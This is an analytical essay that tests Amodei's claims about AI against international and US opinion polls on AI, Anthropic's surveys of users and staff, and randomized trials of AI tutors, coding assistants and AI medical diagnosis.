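The strongest support for Amodei comes from polls by Ipsos, which asks people whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2024, 83% of respondents in China said they do, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand. Only 40% said so in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI, reprinted these results in its 2025 edition.

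| Measure | More favourable | Less favourable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about AI overall (Claude users, 2025) | Sub-Saharan Africa, 76% | Western Europe, 64% | About 11 points before rounding |
| Mostly excited (Pew, 2025) | Nigeria, 20% | United States, 10% | 10 points |
| Mostly concerned (Pew, 2025) | India, 19% | United States, 50% | 31 points |
| More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2024) | Indonesia, 80% | Netherlands, 36% | 44 points |

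By two of these measures, the gap among the general public is several times as large as the one Anthropic found among Claude users. Part of the difference comes from comparing single countries, since regional averages smooth out extremes, and the questions also differ. Still, "much more optimistic" fairly describes Indonesians compared with Americans or the Dutch, and Ipsos's data would have supported Amodei's claim better than her own company's data did.

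In a newer international poll, reported by GZERO Media (2026), the British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in eight advanced economies and seven emerging ones. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This figure combines the two groups of countries, so it doesn't show whether, or by how much, concern differs between them.

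### Why online polls flatter poorer countries

Ipsos polls mostly online and warns that its samples in many poorer countries, including Indonesia and Thailand, are more urban, more educated or richer than the general population. This could account for much of the gap.

Suppose that 40% of adults in a poorer country are online and likely to join a survey panel, and 80% of them think AI does more good than harm. Among the other 60%, only half think so. An online poll would show 80%, but the true figure for the country is 62%. In a richer country, 95% of adults are online and 40% of them think AI does more good than harm, compared with 30% of the rest. The poll would show 40%, and the true figure is 39.5%. The two polls would show a gap of 40 points when the real gap is 22.5.

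Pollsters usually correct their samples by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, sex or education. Weighting can't fully correct for the exclusion of people without internet access from online polls. If a poll includes too few older women, the pollster can give more weight to those who answered, but they all have internet access and may think quite differently from older women without it.

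Pew's results suggest, but don't prove, that people who are offline are less hopeful about AI. In the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be mostly concerned about AI. If offline people are less hopeful, a poll that leaves them out would make a country look more hopeful than it is, especially where many people are offline.

Pew avoided most of this bias by interviewing people at home in many of the poorer countries, including India and Nigeria, so its results for these countries deserve more weight than Ipsos's. But people may give an interviewer in their home a more polite and cheerful answer than they would give on a website.

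### What Americans fear

The Public Record is the most detailed single-country survey of fears about AI. YouGov, a polling company, recruited the 51,993 respondents from its online panel, and Anthropic weighted their answers to match the American population aged 16 and over. Respondents rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms on a five-point scale. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by cognitive dependency (56%) and misinformation (52%).

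Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose "somewhat worried", the second of five points, or higher. The 64% therefore includes people with mild worries as well as people with severe ones. The sample of 50,000 was large enough that chance would normally move the national figures by only about 0.6 points. But people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than other people, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that.

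AI's effect on jobs was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. Pew also found little difference by party in 2025, when about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI.

Independent polls from 2026 show an equally gloomy public. In June, according to SSRS, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, so its poll is less prone to volunteer bias than YouGov's. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. Overall feeling about AI was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, on the negative side of the midpoint. People expected AI to help the economy grow but not to provide jobs.

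In most of Pew's 25 countries, older people and women were more likely to be mostly concerned about AI. But Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that young adults, the Americans who use chatbots the most, had become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health. About half of all US adults also thought AI would make the relationship between patients and doctors worse. Amodei is more hopeful about that relationship, because she expects AI to free doctors to spend more time understanding their patients.

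General concern about AI and worry about job loss varied with education in opposite directions. Across Pew's countries, people with less education were more likely to be mostly concerned about AI. In the Public Record survey, people with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Both can be true because a lawyer can be excited about AI in general and still see that it drafts contracts, while a roofer may dislike AI without expecting it to replace roofers.

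A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia supports this explanation. Most groups of Americans tended to disagree that AI was affecting their own job or career (Akana 2026, *It's You, Not Me*). People with postgraduate degrees were the only demographic group in which agreement slightly outweighed disagreement. Agreement was stronger among top executives and in information, professional and business services, and disagreement was strongest in fields such as construction.

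### The fear of not thinking

Amodei believed that much of the anxiety about AI comes from people no longer using their brains. The Public Record survey partly supports her, since cognitive dependency ranked second among the 20 harms. But Anthropic's researchers call this fear mostly anticipatory, meaning people expect dependency more than they experience it. They asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

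That question is a weak test of whether people have stopped thinking for themselves, because how disrupted they would feel without AI doesn't show whether they have lost an ability. A programmer who relies on Claude would find its absence very disruptive even with every skill intact. A student who has never learned to plan an essay might feel very little disruption in July, when no essays are due, and so not notice the missing skill.

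Rainie and Anderson asked about the experience more directly. Among people who used chatbots, 51% said they felt lazy or were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These answers suggest that the feeling Amodei described is already common. Many of the same users also said that chatbots had helped them learn new things.

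People were even more worried about everyone else. Only 15% of adults were confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, while 55% were not. When asked to choose between two statements, 64% picked the one that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing us in most tasks, and 36% picked the one that AI would free us to find more purpose. There was no option for people who expected neither, so both figures probably include people without a firm opinion.

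### Trust in AI companies

Amodei told the students that technology companies and regulators should work together, but the public has little trust in either. In the Public Record survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

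To its credit, Anthropic published this result about its own industry less than two weeks after announcing its plan to sell shares. But the question was about AI companies in general, so we can't tell whether people trust Anthropic more than its competitors.

Although trust in government was low, 71% said that the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, 44% included putting safety ahead of growth, and only 27% included slowing development for the sake of safety.

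The people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted every institution more than other people did, including AI companies, and were less likely to want development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved, about the same share as among everyone else. Using AI every day doesn't seem to persuade people that the companies can manage without supervision.

### Claude users and their jobs

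Anthropic's Economic Index Survey covers what heavier AI users expect for themselves. Its sample differs greatly from the general public. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and another 23% were managers.

Early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their jobs and gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could already do. Estimates from people in their first year were about 10 percentage points higher than those from people with at least 15 years' experience. Senior workers seemed to agree that their junior colleagues were at risk. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year, while 10% thought they were likely to lose their own. Payroll records and hiring studies also show young workers doing worse, so this difference probably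 reflects more than people's tendency to think misfortune will strike someone else.

Survey respondents in lower-income countries were more worried about job loss, for themselves and for others, which complicates the idea of a hopeful Global South. In the 81,000 interviews, people in poorer regions had mentioned jobs less often. The two results may be compatible, because survey respondents estimated the likelihood of job loss within a year for any reason, and jobs in poorer countries may be less secure for reasons unrelated to AI. Only 38% of respondents who expected to lose their own job gave AI as the reason.

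Most surprisingly, the people who delegate the most to AI expected it to take over more of their tasks within a year, yet they were more optimistic than other users about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. They were also more optimistic about its effect on the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work, and more likely to say that it had made their skills more valuable. Amodei told the students that AI enables work and rarely replaces it, but these users seem to feel that it both enables and replaces their work.

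### What Anthropic's staff expect

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's employees and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. The staff poll had 1,334 responses, covering every department. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
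| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (workers) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 (workers) | 5% | Over half |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so nobody directly predicted growth of 17.1%. Both figures would be highly unusual for a country that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

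The gap in the first row is probably wider than it looks, because the researchers left out members of the public who answered "don't know" when they calculated the percentages. Between 12% and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question, according to 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. If 15% answered "don't know" about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who expected one would be about 33% of all adults. Staff could not answer "don't know", though they could skip questions.

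When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed about what AI will be able to do, but in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found this link to be very similar in the two groups, so the staff don't have a different theory in which AI does most of the work and everyone keeps a job. Amodei's claim that AI mostly complements workers was about the present, but many of her own staff expect much more disruption within four years.

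### Does using AI make people less afraid?

In the Public Record survey, 54% of people who used AI every day at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Daily users were also less worried about cognitive dependency (46%) than people who never used AI at work (62%). An AI company has an interest in concluding that using its product makes people less worried.

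Anthropic's researchers are more careful. They suggest that practice may help people use AI alongside their jobs, or may show them what AI can't do, but they say there could be other reasons. Those other reasons could explain the whole difference, even if using AI doesn't calm anyone.

Daily users of AI could be less worried than non-users about losing jobs to it even if using it changed nobody's mind. In a hypothetical country where everyone is either a technology enthusiast or a sceptic, 40% of enthusiasts and 75% of sceptics worry about losing jobs to AI. Using AI has no effect on either group, but enthusiasts are much more likely to take it up. If 60% of daily users and one in seven non-users are enthusiasts, 54% of daily users and 70% of non-users will be worried, which are the figures Anthropic found.

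Some evidence supports this kind of sorting. Nearly two-thirds of people who used AI daily at work and at home said they usually tried new technology before most others or adopted it early, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic says these users are probably less worried because they have the outlook of early adopters.

Employment could produce the same pattern. People who use AI daily at work all have jobs, and anyone who loses that job to AI leaves the group. The remaining users would look calmer because the people with the most reason to worry were no longer counted.

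Education probably has the opposite effect. People with more education use AI more and worry more about job loss, which should make users look more worried. If we compared users and non-users with the same education, the gap might be wider than 16 points, but the comparison still wouldn't show whether using AI had caused it.

The finding about people who delegate a lot to Claude has the same weakness. To check whether early adopters explained it, Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, and the result hardly changed. That helps, but someone who joined last month can be as enthusiastic as someone who joined two years ago. Anthropic also measured people's use of Claude from mid-May to early June, after the survey had opened, so the data can't show that people delegated first and became optimistic later.

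Other evidence counts against the idea that using AI simply calms people's fears. In its study of the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic found that the people AI had sped up most were more worried about displacement. Anthropic's staff, who see Claude's limits every day, expect AI to do far more than the public expects. If experience mainly taught people that AI was less capable than they had feared, we would expect the opposite.

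Americans as a whole have not become less worried about AI either, even as more of them use it. Weekly use of chatbots rose by 13 percentage points between early 2025 and May 2026, while Pew's measure of concern went from 50% to 52%, a change small enough to be due to chance. AI may have reassured its new users while worrying news or more capable models offset the effect.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could find 2,000 people who don't use AI, give a random half of them access and some training for six months, and ask everyone about their fears before and after. Enthusiasts would be about equally common in both groups, so a difference at the end would be good evidence that using AI had changed people's minds. A drop in fear would not show that their jobs were any safer.

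## Experiments on learning, thinking and medical advice with AI

Several groups have run randomized experiments with students and programmers to test whether AI causes people to lose the habit of thinking. Polls can show how many people fear this loss, but not whether AI causes it. Other groups have run experiments on medical diagnosis, a subject on which Amodei based her claims on her own experience as a patient.

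According to McDowell's transcript, she also admitted to asking an AI tool for something she could have worked out herself, then trusting the answer blindly. She wanted guardrails that would let people stop thinking for themselves only if they were "really" trying to. She gave learning mode as an example of a better approach.

### How learning mode works

A student stuck on an essay can ask Claude to fix it and get back a finished essay. In learning mode, Claude instead asks questions and gives hints so that students can fix it themselves. Anthropic first offered the mode to universities and then opened it to everyone, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Users choose "Learning" from a menu of styles and can turn it off at any time.

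Written instructions are enough to make a model behave like this. Northeastern University's *Claude Learning Mode Prompt Sample* (2025) tells Claude to act as a tutor when a student wants to understand a concept or work through a problem. Claude should then ask leading questions, nudge the student away from mistakes, and not solve homework directly. If the student asks for flashcards or a summary, Claude should simply make them.

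Learning mode does not meet Amodei's standard. Claude gives the answer by default, so it takes a student more effort to learn than to avoid learning. A student with an essay due at midnight can turn learning mode off with one click.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a randomized trial of learning mode. The closest test of the idea is a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised with only books and notes. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did only about as well on the exam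 as the students who had practised without AI. The researchers had also given that version the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so we can't credit its results to withholding answers alone.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Anthropic has tested how adults learn with an ordinary AI assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. None knew Trio. All of them completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks.

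The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a programmer needs most when code written by AI doesn't work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Researchers compare results from different tests using the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The gap on the quiz was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 23rd percentile.

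Shen and Tamkin also looked at how people had used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code saved some time but learned little about the library. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better on the quiz. This fits Amodei's distinction between using AI as a tutor and using it to avoid thinking. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and more curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more with any tool. Some of the groups also had only a handful of people.

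Anthropic notes in its account of the trial that people will still need these skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work. The result was awkward for Anthropic to publish because it sells a coding assistant. The quiz came right after the tasks and covered one library, so it can't show whether months of using AI make someone a worse programmer, let alone a worse thinker.

The best-known study of thinking has a similar limit. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written. That supports the feeling Amodei described, of not engaging one's brain. But being less engaged while using ChatGPT doesn't mean that people become less able to think without it. To show lasting harm,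 researchers would have to follow people for much longer.

### Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, Google's equivalent of learning mode, with 1,763 students from 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks.

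The teacher introduced each lesson, had students work through it in pairs with Google's model Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests before and after.

The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This sounds more impressive than it is, because it implies that a typical student there gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

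Classes used the tool for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Students rarely pressed it for answers, perhaps because they were working with a partner while a teacher walked around the room.

In this trial, students who started out weaker gained less, though they had the most need for the kind of help Amodei described when she imagined Claude as an individual professor for each student. The researchers estimated that a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student equally far below average gained only 0.06.

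Google was testing its own product, though it registered its plan in advance and hired outsiders to do the testing. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took the final test, and dropping out was unrelated to a student's group. A harder problem is that the Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and had specially structured lessons. The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much of the gain came from AI.

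### Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial, which ran in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended short remedial sessions every day. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Like learning mode, Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, many of which included practice software without an AI tutor.

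Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would produce a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. They say these gains are about what Khan Academy would have produced without the tutor.

Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. The typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked for help in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo's window open automatically, but students used it no more than before. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for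 a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

### Universities

The worst result for an AI tutor comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer a tutor based on GPT-4o in autumn 2025. The instructors taught 2,379 students. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in sections without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes.

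Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access to the tutor ever used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 2 standard deviations or more. A loss that large would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe after one or two conversations.

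Either the tutor affected students who never opened it or something else lowered the grades. An official AI tutor might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Or the instructors with the tutor may have happened to grade more strictly, since random assignment can easily leave such differences among only 30 people. The trial also didn't test anything like learning mode, because the tutor gave students the answer by default and only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guides students towards it.

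A larger trial, published in November, had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own classes. Some built tutors that questioned students about their reasoning, and others built practice exams or had AI play a client for students to interview. The researchers then chose at random which of the 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, would use the tools at once and which would wait a term.

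Students in the classes with these tools gained 0.32 standard deviations compared with the others on exams without AI. As in Sierra Leone, the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The instructors knew which classes had the tools, and those who had spent weeks building a tutor may also have taught with more energy. The trial was too small to show which designs worked.

### What separates the good results from the bad

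The table lists these trials and one more, from *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* by Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025). In that trial, 334 university students studied for an exam, with or without an AI tutor, and were paid for good results.

| Trial | How people used AI | Effect in standard deviations | Where it would leave a student from the middle of the group |
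|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | As an assistant that could do the task | −0.74 | 23rd percentile |
| Liu and colleagues | As an optional tutor that usually gave answers | −0.37 | 36th percentile |
| Oreopoulos and Low | As an optional tutor that withheld answers | +0.06 to +0.08 | About the 53rd percentile |
| Fischer and colleagues | As a tutor for a paid exam | +0.23 | 59th percentile |
| Google and Fab AI | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
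| Li and colleagues | In tools designed by the instructor | +0.32 | 63rd percentile |

AI may help when a teacher plans how students will use it and do harm when students are left alone with it, but this is still a guess. Li and colleagues give the instructors much of the credit for their result, and Google credits the teachers in Sierra Leone. Both may be right, but none of these trials randomly assigned some classes a tool designed by their teacher and other classes a standard one. The trials also differ in the students' age, the subject, the model and what the AI was compared with. Replacing an ordinary lesson in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, may be easier than improving on a small remedial group in Tennessee that already has software.

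We can be more confident about the effects of features that researchers varied at random within a single trial. In Turkey, the chatbot version that gave hints avoided the harm that the ordinary one did. But more restriction isn't always better. In the trial by Fischer and colleagues, students who had to read on their own before using the tutor did significantly worse than students who could use it throughout. The students in this trial had a reason to learn, because they would be paid for doing well on the exam.

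Practice that suits the student also seems to help. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment by Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, in which an AI tutor adjusted the difficulty of problems to each student. These students did better on the final exam than students who got a fixed set of problems. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who had AI help after a mistake were more likely to get their next attempt right. The evidence that they remembered more later was weaker.

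*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students learned about as much from the AI tutors as from the human tutors. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems, so students did not have to know what to ask.

Amodei is therefore right that AI can help or hinder learning, and the trial in Turkey supports the idea behind learning mode. But learning mode depends on students choosing it and asking good questions, and in Tennessee most students did not ask for help even when it was one click away.

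### Is Claude better than a doctor?

Amodei's remark that Claude had been right more often than her doctors is based on one person's experience, and we don't know how many cases there were or how she found out who was right. People also tend to remember a machine catching something a doctor missed better than they remember its mistakes. If she gave Claude the results of tests her doctors had ordered, Claude was starting from their work.

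Experiments make her story more believable. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal Science on MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosis. As Microsoft described the system in 2025, a language model plays a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other's reasoning. In the new study, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

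The journal's cases are unusually difficult, and a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist. The system's lead on the emergency cases is harder to discount. The larger difference from Amodei's situation is that a simulated patient gives clear and accurate answers, while she was typing her own description into a chat product and had to decide what to mention.

### Why a good model may not help a patient much

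In a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how much the value of a chatbot's medical advice depends on the person using it. They gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

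The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. They were also no better at deciding where to seek help.

Many participants left out important symptoms and often got no follow-up questions about them from the models. The models' answers also listed several conditions, some of them wrong, and participants did not always pick the right one. These losses can compound even when the model is accurate. Suppose a user mentions the important symptoms 70% of the time, the model's answer includes the right condition in 95% of those cases, and the user picks it out half the time. The user will end up with the right condition in only 33% of all cases.

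The models in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. Better questions probably matter more, because the models in this trial already had enough knowledge, and a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter can still answer questions about them. In a study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, published in Nature in 2025, actors played patients in typed consultations and the chatbot led the questioning. Specialists judged its diagnoses more accurate than those of primary care doctors who had interviewed the same actors.

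Amodei told the student to think of Claude as a friend who is a really good doctor but perhaps not a specialist, and who can help you prepare to talk to one. That is a sensible use, because the specialist can examine the patient and ask about anything they left out. Her rule of always checking with a professional can be useful even if Claude is right more often than her doctors. Suppose that an AI model is right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 47%, as in the emergency cases, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will then be wrong in about 11% of cases, and if they disagree, the patient knows that another test may be worthwhile. The real figure would be higher, because some cases are hard for everyone.

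For a model to help, the doctor also has to take its answer seriously. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

### Do patients do better if they like their doctor?

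Amodei was right that a body of research links liking one's doctor to better results, but the strength of the link depends on which results are measured. In 2017, Johanna Birkhäuer and colleagues pooled 47 studies of patients' trust and found an average correlation of 0.24 with health outcomes. The correlation was 0.30 for outcomes patients reported themselves, such as symptoms and quality of life, and about zero for objective measures.

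Better health could also be causing the trust, so randomized trials are more useful. John Kelley and colleagues pooled 13 of them in 2014. In each trial, researchers changed how clinicians dealt with patients, often by training them to communicate better, and measured the effect on health. These clinicians' patients did 0.11 standard deviations better on average, which would move a patient from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. So the relationship between clinician and patient seems to have a small effect on health.

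In 2018, Jeremy Howick and colleagues pooled trials of more empathetic consultations and found a somewhat larger benefit, about 0.18 standard deviations, mainly on outcomes such as pain and anxiety. Relief from pain and anxiety is a good reason to want a kind doctor, even if blood tests don't detect it.

Being happy with a doctor is not always a sign of good care. In a 2012 study of nearly 52,000 American adults, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that the most satisfied patients spent more on prescription drugs and had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied, after adjusting for differences in health. Sicker people may be more grateful to their doctors, so satisfaction may not have caused any harm. But some doctors may please patients by agreeing to treatment they don't need.

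Amodei guessed that well-liked doctors get better results because they try harder to understand what is wrong. If she is right, part of the benefit comes from better diagnosis, the skill she expects AI to take over. AI may also take over the work of understanding how patients feel. In the AMIE study, the actors rated the chatbot above the doctors on nearly every measure, including empathy, although the doctors could only type and so could not use their voice, facial expressions or touch.
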